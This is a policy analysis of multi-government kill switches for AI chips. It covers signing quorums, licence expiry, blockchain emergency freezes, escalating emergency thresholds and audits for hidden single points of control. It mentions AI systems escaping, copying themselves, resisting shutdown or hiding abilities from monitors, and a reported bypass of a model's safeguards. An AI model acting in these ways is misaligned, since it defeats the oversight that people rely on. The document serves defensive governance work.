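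Officials must next find the right chips. *AI Kill Switches*, by Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji, lists what officials may need to know before they order a shutdown: where the incident is coming from, which measure would stop it with the least disruption, who controls that measure and how to reach them. If someone is misusing a commercial model, the company can cut off their access. Stopping an AI agent that has escaped without its developer's knowledge may require several broader measures and more coordination. To send a command to chips, officials also need the chips' identification numbers. An official register could supply these within minutes for a known data centre, but not for smuggled chips in a hidden one.

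### Signing in three seconds

A public service called drand shows how quickly separate organisations can sign together. It publishes random numbers that nobody can predict or bias, and derives each one from a threshold signature. According to drand (2023), its newer network produces a joint signature every three seconds, and any 12 of its 22 servers can make one. An older network on the same servers had by then signed every 30 seconds for three years without a miss, producing about three million signatures. According to drand's website, 15 independent organisations run the network.

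A quorum of states would not need to be much slower. Of the two threshold versions of ML-DSA described earlier, even the one with more rounds of messages would probably take less than 20 seconds to produce a signature.

However, drand's servers sign the next number in a sequence, so no official has to decide whether to approve the message. Their keys are also on machines that are always connected. A government that keeps its key in an offline vault has to get authorized staff to the vault and open it. The DNS root key ceremony of February 2020 started three days late because of a broken safe. Signing takes seconds only if every key holder has a device ready and someone on duty to use it.

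### How long enough replies take

Suppose seven key holders each take two hours on average to approve a stop command, independently of one another. Suppose also that their approval times follow an exponential distribution, which means a holder who has not yet replied is equally likely to do so in any given minute, however long the request has been waiting.

While all seven are considering the request, the first approval takes 2/7 of an hour on average, or about 17 minutes. Six holders are then left, so the second approval takes another 2/6 of an hour, and the third another 2/5. Three approvals therefore take 1.02 hours. In general, if each of n holders takes m hours on average, the expected wait for k approvals is:

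m × (1/n + 1/(n − 1) + … + 1/(n − k + 1))

The average hides the occasional very slow reply, so the table also shows how long it takes to complete 95% of requests:

| Approvals needed | Average wait (hours) | 95% of requests finish within (hours) |
|---|---|---|
| One fixed signer | 2.0 | 6.0 |
| Any 3 of 7 | 1.0 | 2.2 |
| Any 4 of 7 | 1.5 | 3.0 |
| Any 5 of 7 | 2.2 | 4.1 |
| Any 6 of 7 | 3.2 | 5.9 |
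| All 7 | 5.2 | 9.8 |

A modest quorum can be faster than a single signer because it does not have to wait for any particular person. If one minister is on a plane, the others can still authorize the command. Collecting any five of seven signatures takes slightly longer on average than getting one from a fixed signer, but it is much less likely to take all day. Requiring unanimity removes this advantage because the command must wait for the slowest government.

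A single signer is more likely than a quorum to meet a very short deadline. Under the same assumptions, one fixed signer has a 22% chance of replying within half an hour, compared with a 19% chance of getting any three of seven approvals and a 0.7% chance of getting five. A quorum that might face such a deadline needs faster members, and changing the threshold will not make up for slow ones. If every government had a duty officer with the power to sign, and the officers took ten minutes on average, five approvals would take about 11 minutes. But the officers would then be making a decision that their governments might want to reserve for ministers.

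### When the holders share a doubt

In a real emergency the replies would probably not be independent. All seven governments might have the same disputed warning and be waiting for the same laboratory to confirm it. If confirmation took six hours, every average in the table would rise by six hours. Any three approvals would take 7.0 hours and one fixed signer 8.0, so the quorum would save an eighth of the time instead of half. A single authority willing to act before the laboratory reported would be faster than either.

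Refusals also increase the wait. Under a 5-of-7 rule, one refusal raises the average from 2.2 hours to 2.9, and a second raises it to 4.6, because all five remaining holders must then approve. A third refusal causes a deadlock, because only four holders are left to sign.

Governments may also wait to see what others do. If each one started its two hours of deliberation only after the previous one had signed, five signatures would take ten hours. Whoever coordinates the request should therefore send the same evidence to every holder at once. Keeping signatures secret until there are enough may also help, because nobody would have to be seen going first.

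Holders may be slow to approve a shutdown that would harm their own interests. Michael Vermeer of RAND told Hall that incentives discourage using a kill switch even where one is easy to build, since a shutdown carries competitive and operational costs. In a chip scheme, the government whose companies rent the data centre would bear those costs, and it might also know the most about what the data centre is doing. Mark Nitzberg says in the same article that people may have to decide before they have all the information.

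### The time left on a licence

Chips that need licences keep running after the key holders refuse a renewal, until the current licence expires. The two licences a day in Petrie's calculation would each last about 12 hours. If a refusal comes at a random moment, the chips would run for another six hours on average and 12 at worst.

That assumes the owner renews each licence at the last moment. A careful owner would renew with half the time left, to allow for a network failure of up to six hours. Six to 12 hours would then remain after a refusal, or nine on average.

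An owner might also build up a reserve of licensed computing time. In Petrie's design, each valid licence adds to a block's allowance, so an owner who requested four licences in a morning could accumulate two days of computing. To prevent this, the key holders would need to count the licences they issue, or the chipmaker would need to build a maximum allowance into each block.

The published suggestions for how often chips should hear from the authorities range from a minute to several days:

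| Source | Interval | Average time left after a refusal | Messages per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nitzberg, in Hall | 1 minute | 30 seconds | 525,600 |
| Dalrymple | 10 minutes | 5 minutes | 52,560 |
| Petrie's calculation | 12 hours | 6 hours | 730 |
| Petrie's "days", taken as three | 3 days | 36 hours | 122 |

Dalrymple wants authorities to be able to change the rules on a chip about every ten minutes, partly so they can respond to an AI catastrophe. Because an owner could block an update, an emergency response that fast would require the old rules to expire after ten minutes.

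A rough total shows which delays are worth shortening. Suppose detection and finding the chips take half an hour each, and five of seven holders have to agree either to send a stop command or to withhold a licence:

| Stage | Stop command, cooperative owner | 10-minute licence | 12-hour licence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detect the problem | 30 min | 30 min | 30 min |
| Find the chips | 30 min | 30 min | 30 min |
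| Persuade five holders | 2 h 11 min | 2 h 11 min | 2 h 11 min |
| Sign | 3 seconds | Not needed | Not needed |
| Deliver and take effect | 1 min | 5 min | 6 h |
| **Total** | **3 h 12 min** | **3 h 16 min** | **9 h 11 min** |

Shortening a chip's licence from 12 hours to ten minutes cuts the average wait for it to expire by almost six hours. Shortening it further to one minute saves less than five more minutes and makes the chips far more vulnerable to network failures. An interval of about ten minutes is therefore short enough for any decision that takes governments hours. An hour would still be reasonable for a data centre with an unreliable connection, since the average wait would be only 30 minutes.

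The holders can use both methods together. A cooperative owner would carry out the stop command within a minute, and an owner who blocked it would lose power when the licence ran out.

The two hours of persuasion in the licence columns apply if each government's server renews licences automatically and officials have to agree to remove the data centre from their lists. If officials approved every renewal by hand, the chips would stop unless enough of them agreed to continue. Nobody would have to persuade officials to stop the chips, but the chips might also stop by accident if too few officials were available to approve a renewal, for example on a public holiday.

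### Three blockchain emergencies

No group of states has jointly shut down AI chips, but operators of cryptocurrency networks have acted together against thieves several times. These networks keep public, timestamped records of transactions, so the delays are easier to measure than in most emergencies.

In May 2025, thieves took $223 million from Cetus, an exchange on the Sui blockchain. Sui depends on validators, computers run by different organisations that must agree on each transaction. ITC.ua gives this timeline in UTC:

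- **10:30** The theft begins.
- **10:40** Monitoring systems detect unusual activity.
- **10:53** The Cetus team identifies the source.
- **10:57** The main pools of money shut down.
- **11:20** All the relevant contracts are disabled.
- **12:50** Validators start refusing transactions from the thieves' addresses.

Cetus disabled its own contracts within 50 minutes of the theft, but getting the validators to act took another hour and a half. Once validators with more than a third of the voting power were refusing the thieves' transactions, the thieves could not move the money that was still on Sui. Those validators acted like a blocking coalition in a licence scheme.

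The Sui validators acted without a formal vote. Blockworks reports that they froze about $160 million by coordinating with the Sui Foundation and changing a configuration file (ITC.ua puts the amount at $174 million). Programmers also proposed recovering the money by bypassing the usual signature checks, but the proposal's backers withdrew it within hours because of strong opposition. The community then held a vote on recovering the money, scheduled to last a week. People agreed to freeze the money much more quickly than to transfer it.

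The operators of BNB Chain faced a similar emergency in October 2022. The Block's *BNB Chain resumes service after hacker siphons at least $100 million* says a thief obtained two million BNB tokens, worth about $560 million, at around 6 p.m. Eastern Time on 6 October. BNB Chain (2022) explained that the shutdown was delayed because it had to contact 26 active validators in different time zones "one by one". Its statement doesn't give the time of the shutdown, but Fortune (2022) reported a pause that evening. About $100 million had left the chain by then. The chain restarted at around 06:40 UTC the next morning, according to CoinDesk (2022), less than nine hours after the theft.

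The validators may have acted this quickly partly because they lacked independence. BNB Chain has close links to the cryptocurrency exchange Binance, whose chief executive, Changpeng Zhao, announced that "we have asked all validators" to suspend the network. Validators that stop when one company asks can respond quickly to a theft, but they offer little protection against that company.

The slowest case is the most relevant to a chip quorum, because it involved a fixed threshold and real disagreement. On Saturday 18 April 2026, a thief took about $292 million in tokens from the project Kelp DAO. The Block's *Kelp DAO's rsETH bridge apparently exploited for roughly $292 million* reports that the theft happened at 17:35 UTC and that Kelp's own emergency key holders paused its main contracts 46 minutes later, at 18:21.

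By then some of the proceeds were out of Kelp's reach. About $71 million in ether ended up on Arbitrum, a network built on top of Ethereum, whose security council can take emergency action with nine of its twelve members' signatures. The council froze the money at 11:26 p.m. Eastern Time on Monday 20 April, according to The Defiant's *Arbitrum Freezes 30,766 ETH Linked to KelpDAO Exploit*, about 58 hours after the theft. (The council's own notice gives the date as 21 April.)

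With twelve members who each took two hours on average, the formula above predicts 2.5 hours for nine approvals, but the real delay was more than 20 times as long. Index.vn reports that Steven Goldfeder, a co-founder of the company that develops Arbitrum, said the council at first leaned towards leaving the money alone. One member, Griff Green, described "countless hours of debates, technical, practical, ethical and political" in a post quoted by MetaTrader's *Arbitrum Acts Fast*.

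Working out how to move the ether also took some of the time. Arbitrum's *Security Council Emergency Action* (2026) explains that the council temporarily altered one of the network's core contracts so that it could send a transaction as if it were the thief. It moved the ether to an address that only a later decision by Arbitrum's governance can unlock, then restored the contract. Contributors had to write this procedure, and the council had to check it before signing. Kelp's pause, by contrast, used an existing command designed for that purpose.

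A chip quorum could avoid much of that delay by preparing and testing its commands in advance, leaving only the list of chips and the dates to fill in. It could also agree in advance on what would justify a stop. Several users on Arbitrum's forum welcomed the freeze but asked the council to publish criteria for using the power again.

Governments will probably still be slower than these groups. The thefts were visible on a public ledger and nobody doubted that they were crimes, whereas a warning about an AI project might be secret and concern something that hasn't happened yet. These are also cases in which people agreed in time. The Arbitrum council could deliberate for 58 hours only because the thief had not moved the money.

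### The case for one decision-maker

The president of the United States can order the use of nuclear weapons without anyone else's agreement. The usual justification is that a missile fired from the other side of the world could arrive in about half an hour, and the president might have only a few minutes to respond. If Congress or an ally had to vote first, the order might come too late.

Permissive action links, the coded locks on nuclear weapons that Sastry and colleagues cite as a precedent for shared control, prevent a weapon's crew or a thief from arming it without a code that higher authorities control. The president alone still decides whether to order the weapon's use, although several people have to cooperate to carry out the order. A chip scheme modelled on these locks would protect against rogue operators and thieves, but would leave the decision to disable or throttle chips with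 one government.

Some AI emergencies might be as urgent as a missile attack. A model could copy itself to other computers within minutes, and five governments that needed two hours to agree would be too late to contain it. But a dangerous training run usually takes weeks or months, so a delay of a day would seldom matter.

Letting one party authorize a command is also easier to justify when mistakes are reversible. A missile strike can't be undone, but chips can restart after a mistaken stop, and the harm then depends on how long they stay off.

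### The June 2026 directive

The US order that cut foreigners' access to Anthropic's newest models, described earlier, shows how fast one government can act and how long it can take to undo the result. Anthropic released Fable 5, and a less restricted version called Mythos 5 for selected partners, on Tuesday 9 June. The order arrived at 5:21 p.m. Eastern Time that Friday and gave no specific details of the security concern, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). Anthropic complied the same day.

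The government did not publish the order, as Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* notes, so most of the detail comes from Anthropic, the company it targeted. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says the government had learned of a report by Amazon researchers, who bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and used it to find several software vulnerabilities. In one case, the model also wrote code showing how to exploit the flaw. Anthropic found that every other model it tested, including some much weaker ones, could write an equivalent demonstration.

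The government allowed a group of American organisations to use Mythos 5 again on 26 June. It lifted the controls on both models on the evening of 30 June, and access to Fable 5 returned the next day. Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026) reported that the models had by then been unavailable to the public for 18 days. Anthropic had meanwhile trained a new filter that blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time.

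A quorum would probably have asked for more evidence first. Anthropic says it initially received only a verbal account of the bypass, and other governments could have run the same requests on older models before agreeing to an order. That might have taken days, and if the danger was real, it would have continued during that time. The government may have known things it did not tell Anthropic, so the outcome does not prove that the original decision was careless.

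The AI Kill Switch Act would also give the decision to one official, but with more limits. The U.S. House of Representatives lists the bill as introduced on 23 July. In a draft dated ten days earlier, the Secretary of Homeland Security must consult the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence before issuing an order, although neither of them can block it. The order must be proportionate and respond to an incident that has already occurred, such as:

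- an AI system unintentionally causing at least ten deaths or $100 million of damage
- interference with a lawful instruction to shut a system down
- a system hiding its abilities or actions from those monitoring it
- a system pursuing goals that its developer did not intend.

The bypass reported in June would probably not have met any of these tests. A company that received an order would have to obey it as soon as practicable or face a fine of up to $20 million a day. It would have 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider, but the order would stay in force in the meantime. If the Secretary did not answer within five days, the request would count as refused. The company would also have 60 days to ask a federal appeals court to review the order.

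This is a fast way to start a shutdown. Reconsideration could take a week, which is shorter than the 18 days in June, but the same official who issued the order reconsiders it. The order also goes to a company that can read it and respond, whereas a command built into chips would take effect without the company's help.

Whether faster authorization justifies more errors depends on how much harm an hour of real danger does compared with an hour of needless shutdown. Suppose half of all warnings are false and a single authority acts on every one. A quorum takes seven hours longer but rejects half of the false warnings and approves all the genuine ones. If a wrongful stop lasts 18 days, as in June, the quorum prevents an average of 108 hours of needless shutdown per warning but adds an average of 3.5 hours of real danger. The single authority is the better choice only if an hour of danger does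 more than about 31 times as much harm as an hour of needless shutdown.

The harm could easily be that great if a system is helping someone make a biological weapon, but it would not be if the system finds software flaws that other models can also find. If a wrongful stop lasted one day instead of 18, the ratio would fall to about 1.7, so the case for letting one authority act alone is much stronger when its orders expire quickly.

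## Faster emergency measures that expire

A wrongful order does less damage if it ends soon, so a scheme can let a few key holders issue a brief order and require more signatures to continue it. ZKsync, a network built on top of Ethereum, works this way. Under ZKsync's *Schedule 3*, three members of its eight-member security council can freeze the network for 12 hours, and six can freeze it for seven days. After using both freezes, the council cannot start another until an emergency upgrade passes. An emergency upgrade requires approval from six council members, five signers from a second body called the Guardians, and three from the ZKsync Foundation.

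The council used to have twelve members. When ZKsync proposed cutting it to eight, the plan lowered the other thresholds in proportion but kept the threshold for the short freeze at three, so that a minimum number of people would always have to take part.

### Ackerman's rising majorities

Constitutional lawyers have long argued about how to give a government extra powers in an emergency without letting it keep them. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the Yale law professor Bruce Ackerman (2004), in *The Emergency Constitution*, proposed that emergency powers should need more votes each time a legislature renews them:

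| Stage | Approval needed | Equivalent among seven key holders |
|---|---|---|
| First week, or two if the legislature is not sitting | The executive alone | 1 |
| Next two or three months | More than half the legislature | 4 |
| Next two months | 60% | 5 |
| Next two months | 70% | 5 |
| Every two months after that | 80% | 6 |

Ackerman calls this a "supermajoritarian escalator". As the threshold rises, an ever smaller minority can end the emergency. Legislators who supported it at first can oppose it later without looking weak, and a president who will soon need the opposition's votes has reason to use emergency powers carefully. Opposition parties would also hold most seats on the oversight committees, which would see every document immediately.

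South Africa has a simpler version, in which later renewals need the votes of 60% of the National Assembly. Ackerman doubts this is enough, because one party then held 266 of the 400 seats and could have renewed an emergency alone. A bloc that controlled five of seven chip keys could likewise renew an emergency measure alone at any threshold up to five.

Poland limits a state of emergency to 90 days, with a single extension of up to 60. Ackerman rejects a fixed limit because the danger may outlast it, which would tempt the government to break the law. Similarly, if an emergency order to throttle chips reached a fixed limit while the danger remained, a worried government might cut the data centre's power.

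A government could also let one emergency lapse and declare another at the lowest threshold. To prevent this, Ackerman would lower the threshold only gradually. If the last renewal needed an 80% vote, a new declaration would need 70% after two months, 60% after four and a simple majority after six. Ackerman wrote in The American Prospect, "I have no stake in these particular details," and the pattern matters more than the exact figures.

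### Objections to the escalator

Ackerman thought a constitutional amendment was unrealistic in the United States and suggested an ordinary law instead. David Cole, reviewing Ackerman's later book in *The New York Review of Books*, pointed out that Congress could repeal such a law by a simple majority as soon as an 80% vote failed. Minow (2006) made the same objection in *The Constitution as Black Box During National Emergencies*.

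Chips could protect the thresholds better than a legislature could, because they would keep enforcing them until six of the seven holders agreed to a change. ZKsync's rules are looser because six council members can reset the threshold for the 12-hour freeze to any number from one to six. If they set it to one, any member could freeze the network alone.

Cole also doubted that a limited emergency power would stop a government from using its other powers. In the twentieth century, Congress passed some 470 laws delegating emergency powers to the president, and abuses happened anyway. A government that failed to get enough signatures for a chip order could still impose export controls or send police to a data centre on its own territory.

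Minow doubts that the sense of emergency fades with time, since Congress renewed and expanded the post-2001 security powers in 2006. The executive also controls the information that legislators need to judge whether the danger has passed. Key holders could face the same problem, because the government whose intelligence agency reported the danger might be the only one able to tell whether it had passed.

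Tribe and Gudridge (2004), in *The Anti-Emergency Constitution*, argue that politicians will declare emergencies too readily. They imagine a politician telling victims' families that a shopping mall attack that killed a dozen people was not serious enough to justify an emergency. If an attack came every five years and each led to a six-month emergency, a country would spend a tenth of its time under emergency rule. Key holders could face similar pressure. Frazier cites a 2026 poll in which six in ten American adults saw at least a moderate risk that AI will someday destroy humanity.

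Tribe and Gudridge add that repeated votes could polarise a legislature, as undecided members join the larger side. They also complain that Ackerman leaves the emergency powers vague. Chips would avoid this vagueness because they accept only commands their designers have defined, but the holders might then lack a command they needed. Vermeule (2006), in *Self-Defeating Proposals*, rejects the whole approach, arguing that Ackerman's own diagnosis rules out his remedy.

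### A design for seven holders

An escalator for chips could start with a throttle on named clusters, which are groups of chips wired together to work on the same job. The probabilities assume, as before, that each holder has a 5% chance of losing control of its key:

| Measure | Signatures | Time limit | Chance that an attacker captures enough keys |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow named clusters to 20% of full speed | 2 of 7 | 6 hours | 4.4% |
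| Extend the throttle | 4 of 7 | 3 days from the start | 0.02% |
| Order a full stop | 5 of 7 | 14 days | 0.0006% |
| Renew the full stop | 6 of 7 | 14 days each time | 0.00001% |

An attacker is almost as likely to capture two of the seven keys as the only key in a 1-of-1 scheme. But with two keys the attacker could only slow a few clusters for six hours, while the single key would authorize any command.

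Suppose two holders sign a throttle at 02:40 because a model appears to be copying itself into a data centre. The other five have until 08:40 to examine the evidence. The two who started the throttle can never extend it by themselves, but if two of the other five add their signatures to an extension, it can continue for up to three days, longer than the 58 hours the Arbitrum council needed. Otherwise, the chips use their own clocks to return to full speed at 08:40, and no message is needed.

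A six-hour throttle may be too short if everyone is waiting six hours for a laboratory to confirm the warning, as in the earlier example. The fourth signature would then arrive, on average, about a quarter of an hour after the throttle ended. The holders could choose a longer first period, but that would also help an attacker with two keys.

The scheme also needs a way to end a throttle early. ZKsync requires six signatures to lift a freeze that three members can start, so a false alarm may well last the full 12 hours. For the seven chip holders, four signatures would be better. If four holders want to cancel a throttle, at most three want to continue it, so it would end at six hours anyway.

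Licences are less suitable for the first step. For two holders to be able to slow a cluster by refusing to sign, full-speed licences would have to require six signatures, and licences with that threshold would often lapse by accident. Short-term licences with a lower threshold would still be useful as a backup in case the owner blocks the throttle.

### Why a cooldown should apply to each holder

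Without another limit, two holders could sign a new throttle every six hours and slow a cluster permanently. A cooldown prevents this by making them wait before signing another. A 30-day cooldown, for example, would be much weaker if it applied to each pair of holders rather than to each holder, because a holder could sign again during the wait with a different partner.

Suppose an attacker controls holders A, B, C and D. If the cooldown applies to each holder, A and B can sign one throttle and C and D another, for a total of 12 hours in 30 days. If it applies to each pair, the attacker can use AB, AC, AD, BC, BD and CD in turn, for a total of 36 hours:

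| Captured holders | Hours of throttling if the cooldown applies to holders | Hours if it applies to pairs |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6 | 6 |
| 3 | 6 | 18 |
| 4 | 12 | 36 |
| 5 | 12 | 60 |
| 7 | 18 | 126 |

These figures cover only throttles with two signatures. Four captured holders could also sign extensions, so extensions need their own cooldown. Without one, the attacker could extend each of the six throttles to three days and slow the cluster for 18 days out of 30. If each holder could sign one throttle and one extension in 30 days, the total would be three days and six hours.

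The extra six hours come from a second throttle after the extension ends. Ackerman's gradual reduction would prevent it. For 30 days after an extension, a new throttle on the same cluster could require four signatures instead of two.

A cooldown could also apply to the whole group, as it did in ZKsync's original design. According to an audit by OpenZeppelin (2024), a blockchain security company, the council could repeat a 12-hour freeze after three days and a seven-day freeze after two weeks. If the two weeks ran from the start of a freeze, the council could have kept the network frozen half the time. For chips, a group cooldown would also let two captured holders use up everyone's emergency power just before a real attack.

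A cluster should not become immune to further emergency throttling after being throttled once. Otherwise, two friendly governments could throttle it on a Sunday, when it is little used, to protect it for the rest of the month.

To apply a cooldown to each holder, the chip must be able to identify who signed, so the holders need a multisignature. The chip stores the date of each holder's last throttle, and the date must carry over if the holder replaces its key. But chips in different data centres cannot compare their records, so two holders could throttle fifty clusters on the same day with fifty separate orders. Each holder could number its throttle orders and publish them, so that two different orders with the same number would prove that it had cheated. The secure signing processors that Aarne and Petrie suggest could also block a holder from signing a second order within 30 days.

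False alarms also trigger the cooldown. Three fake warnings could lead six holders to sign, leaving only one able to sign a throttle command for the rest of the month. The group would then need four signatures even for a short throttle, so the rules should allow for that.

### Other ways to save time

The holders could also act faster by signing orders beforehand or letting someone else sign for them. The times below use the earlier averages of two hours for a holder and ten minutes for a duty officer:

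| Method | Average time to approve a short throttle | New route to abuse |
|---|---|---|
| Two holders sign when asked | 37 minutes | None |
| Pre-signed order | None, once the agreed event occurs | Someone steals the order |
| A deputy for each holder | 19 minutes | Twice as many people to bribe or deceive |
| Permanent duty desks | 3 minutes | One fake warning reaches every desk |
| Automatic trigger | Seconds | Someone fakes the triggering event |
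| One holder acts and others ratify later | 17 minutes | One captured holder can act alone |

Key holders who pre-sign an order agree in advance on what would justify using it, such as evidence that a model has escaped from a particular data centre. The chip can check the signatures but not whether the agreed event has happened, so a thief could use the order at any time before it expired. Leaving one signature until the emergency would help only a little. If four holders had already signed a full stop, a thief would need just one of the other three keys. The chance of capturing at least one of those three is 14%, compared with 0.0006% for five of seven.

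If the holders notice that a pre-signed order has been stolen, they can invalidate it by sending the chips a harmless command with a higher sequence number. The data centre's owner would willingly deliver this command. However, every ordinary command would also invalidate the pre-signed order, so the holders would have to sign a new one each time.

Deputies reduce the delay when a minister is asleep or travelling. Ackerman notes that Germany's constitution lets a small joint committee act if parliament cannot meet. But a chip cannot verify that a minister is out of reach, so the deputy's key must always work. If the minister and the deputy each have a 5% chance of falling under an attacker's control, adding the deputy raises the chance that an attacker can order a short throttle from 4.4% to 14%.

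Permanent duty desks save more time, but only if the holders staff and test them. A guide that Lewellen co-wrote for OpenZeppelin suggests that a blockchain council might commit to pausing its system within 30 minutes of detecting a serious attack. ZKsync's members commit to responding within six hours. *ZIP-2 — Security Council Response Time Test-Run* describes a drill to test whether the council could collect three signatures within three hours.

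Officers who must sign within minutes have little time to check a warning, and a forger could send the same false warning to all of them. Each officer should therefore have a separate key that the chip accepts only for the six-hour throttle. Extending the throttle would still require the governments' main keys.

Automatic triggers remove the human delay but can produce many false alarms. Suppose software checks each of 1,000 data centres every hour and raises a false alarm once in 100,000 checks, or about 88 times a year. If each false alarm caused a six-hour throttle, the data centres would be throttled for a total of about 528 hours a year. If the software could impose only a ten-minute throttle while a duty officer checked the evidence, the total would be about 15 hours. A rival who learned how to set off the alarm could still do so repeatedly.

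Later ratification lets one holder act at once, but the order lapses unless others approve it by a deadline. Abraham Lincoln suspended the right to challenge detention in court at the start of the American Civil War and trusted Congress to approve the suspension afterwards. Ackerman argues that retroactive approval is not a sufficient check and wants legislators to keep reviewing emergency powers while they are in use. However, an order may achieve its purpose before anyone votes, and the others may approve a bad order to avoid embarrassing an ally.

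A chip could refuse further emergency orders from a holder whose last one failed to win approval. This penalty would discourage repeated false alarms, but it might also make an honest government hesitate. Publishing the reasons for an order afterwards is a milder check. The ZKsync Security Council's *Notice of 2026 Instant Upgrades* (2026) lists the emergency changes the council made that year and separates precautionary repairs from responses to active attacks.

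### The damage a short stop can do

Chips can return to full speed after six hours, but the people who depend on them may take longer to recover. McEachran (2026), in *Preparing for an AI 'kill switch'*, warns that a shutdown could disrupt daily work around the world and that organisations need to plan for one.

Suppose a hospital's scan-reading service normally uses 60% of its computing capacity. A throttle to 20% of capacity would let it handle only a third of the scans that arrive. If the throttle expired after six hours, the service would need another six to clear the backlog. If it took scans in order, one that arrived two hours into the throttle would wait four hours, which could be too long for a stroke patient. The hospital could put urgent cases first, but only if its staff had prepared for this.

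In financial markets, the timing of a throttle can matter more than its length. A normal trading day on the New York Stock Exchange lasts six and a half hours, so a six-hour throttle could affect nearly all of it. Banks that use AI to check trades might have to stop trading, and restarting the chips would not reverse the resulting losses. Officials who knew about the order in advance could also profit from it.

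Six hours is only 0.3% of a rival's 90-day training run. If computing costs $2 per chip per hour, slowing 100,000 chips to 20% for six hours wastes about $1 million, and three days wastes about $11.5 million. The chips in a large run usually have to wait for the slowest one at each step, so throttling even 1,000 of them could delay the rest until the owner removed the throttled chips from the job. A company could also lose its lead because of a short delay if a competitor was about to release a similar model. To contest an extension, the company might have to show foreign governments what it was training.

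Exempting hospitals and other essential services would prevent some of this harm, but it would leave computing power for a dangerous project to use. Suppose 10,000 of a data centre's 100,000 chips are exempt. Slowing the rest to 20% of full speed leaves the equivalent of 28,000 full-speed chips, compared with 20,000 without the exemption. Slowing them to 1% leaves the equivalent of 10,900, compared with 1,000.

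Exemptions therefore weaken a severe throttle much more than a mild one. The owner could also move the dangerous work to the exempt chips. Some versions of a baseline ruleset would make this harder by keeping essential services on small groups of chips with slow outside connections, but that requires buying separate equipment that may sit idle for much of the day.

Advance warning is an easier way to protect some users. Fifteen minutes might be enough for a hospital to switch to a backup service, but it would also give an escaped model time to copy itself elsewhere.

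## Checking whether one actor could still take control

A 5-of-7 rule suggests that five parties would have to conspire to abuse it. The real number may be lower, because one actor may control several keys, or something else that the chips cannot run without. An auditor can work it out in five steps:

1. List the powers that the scheme creates: issuing a stop command, withholding licences, changing the rules and changing the members.
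2. For each power, trace everything that has to work, including the keys, the devices that hold them and the connections that carry messages.
3. Beside each item, write down everyone who could operate it or stop it from working, such as the key holder, its government, its supplier and its landlord.
4. Find every combination of these actors that would be enough to exercise the power, and note the smallest.
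5. Ask who could give orders to the actors in that smallest combination. If one of them answers to another, count the two as one and repeat step 4.

Safety engineers study aircraft and nuclear reactors in much the same way, looking for the smallest combinations of faults that would cause an accident.

### Seven keys and a delivery company

A fictional scheme has seven key holders, A to G. Licences, stop commands and new rules need five signatures, and changing the members needs six. A and B are a regulator and a national laboratory that answer to the same government. C and D are separate states that bought their signing devices from the same supplier, which can send software updates to both. E, F and G have nothing in common. One company carries every licence request from the data centres to the key holders, and every licence back.

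That makes ten actors: the seven holders, the government behind A and B, the supplier and the delivery company. Ten actors can form 1,023 combinations, few enough for a short program to test them all. The smallest ones are:

| Power | Keys needed | Smallest group that could exercise it |
|---|---|---|
| Issue a stop command | 5 signatures | Three: the government, the supplier, and E, F or G |
| Withhold licences | 3 refusals | One: the delivery company |
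| Change the rules | 5 signatures | Three: the same as for a stop command |
| Change the members | 6 signatures | Four: the government, the supplier, and two of E, F and G |
| Prevent a change of members | 2 refusals | One: the government or the supplier |

The delivery company has no key and cannot forge a licence, but if it stops delivering, every chip stops when its current licence runs out. If each key and the company each have a 5% chance of being captured, there is a 5.4% chance that an attacker could withhold licences. Counting only the keys, and treating all seven as independent, would give 0.38%.

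Preventing a change, in the last row, is also a power, though an easy one to overlook. The government behind A and B can block its own removal from the scheme. The supplier can also block a change by sending C and D an update that stops their devices from signing. A faulty update could do the same by accident. That would leave five working devices, and one more absence would stop the licences.

Step 5 may make the result worse. If the delivery company is headquartered in the same country as A and B, their government could order it to stop delivering, much as the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign users in June 2026. The auditor would then count the company and the government as one actor that holds two keys and controls every delivery.

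One simple repair is for D to buy its device elsewhere. A stop command would then take at least four actors instead of three, and no supplier could block a change of members. The table also assumes that the chipmaker cannot sign new firmware alone; if it can, the smallest group in every row is one actor.

### More than one way to deliver a licence

Adding a second delivery route would remove the dependence on one company. It adds less risk than another key holder would, because delivering signed messages doesn't give a company the power to write them. If two independent companies each had a 5% chance of capture and either could deliver the licences, the chance that an attacker could withhold them would fall from 5.4% to about 0.6%.

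The hand-carried storage devices that Petrie suggests as a backup would need little capacity. With the batches of licences described earlier, a data centre with 100,000 chips would send out 3.2 megabytes of requests and get back about 64 megabytes.

The difficulty with using a courier is the travel time. If a licence lasts 12 hours and the owner renews it halfway through, the courier has six hours to make the whole trip and collect the signatures. Ten-minute licences rule out couriers. The key holders could issue longer licences once a network failure began, but then an owner who wanted more time could fake a failure. If the power failed during the trip, the security blocks would generate new random numbers and the licences would not work when they arrived.

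Two delivery companies share a route if both rent space on the same undersea cable, so the auditor should trace messages through the actual equipment. The auditor should also check that the data centre's staff know how to use the backup route. A delivery company may also interfere with a single customer by deliberately dropping some of its requests and blaming the network. Always sending copies by both routes would expose this, because the losses would appear on only one.

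### What the Bybit signers saw

In February 2025, thieves took more than $1.4 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Bybit without forging a signature. *In-Depth Technical Analysis of the Bybit Hack* (Rivas, Santos and Sanz, 2025) explains that Bybit's wallet needed at least three signers and that the attackers altered what those signers saw.

The attackers had broken into the computer of a developer at Safe{Wallet}, which supplied the web page that Bybit used to approve transactions. The page showed a routine transfer. The message the signers approved actually replaced the code controlling the wallet with the attackers' own, according to *Intent-Bound Authorization for Cryptocurrency Withdrawals Under Backend Compromise* (Syed, Khan and Akrama, 2026).

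For chips, the equivalent would be a screen that shows "renew licences for 12 hours" when the actual command replaces three key holders. If all seven holders used the same program to read commands, the audit should count its developer as a single actor who might exercise every power. Raising the threshold from five holders to seven would not help, because the same false screen could deceive all seven.

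Each holder therefore needs a separate signing device that works out what a command does from the exact data it is about to sign and shows the result on its own screen. *Towards Secure Decentralized Applications and Consensus Protocols in Blockchains* (2025) explains that an attacker who tampers with a computer may also tamper with a signing program on the same machine, which could then display harmless details while signing harmful ones.

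In *Behind the Bybit Crypto Theft* (Communications of the ACM), Andrew Fierman of the blockchain analytics company Chainalysis says Bybit's signers approved the transaction without checking its full details on their hardware device. Such checks may be difficult. *What I Sign Is Not What I See* (2026) describes a study in which people interpreted the raw data that cryptocurrency wallets present for signing. The study found misunderstandings and misplaced confidence.

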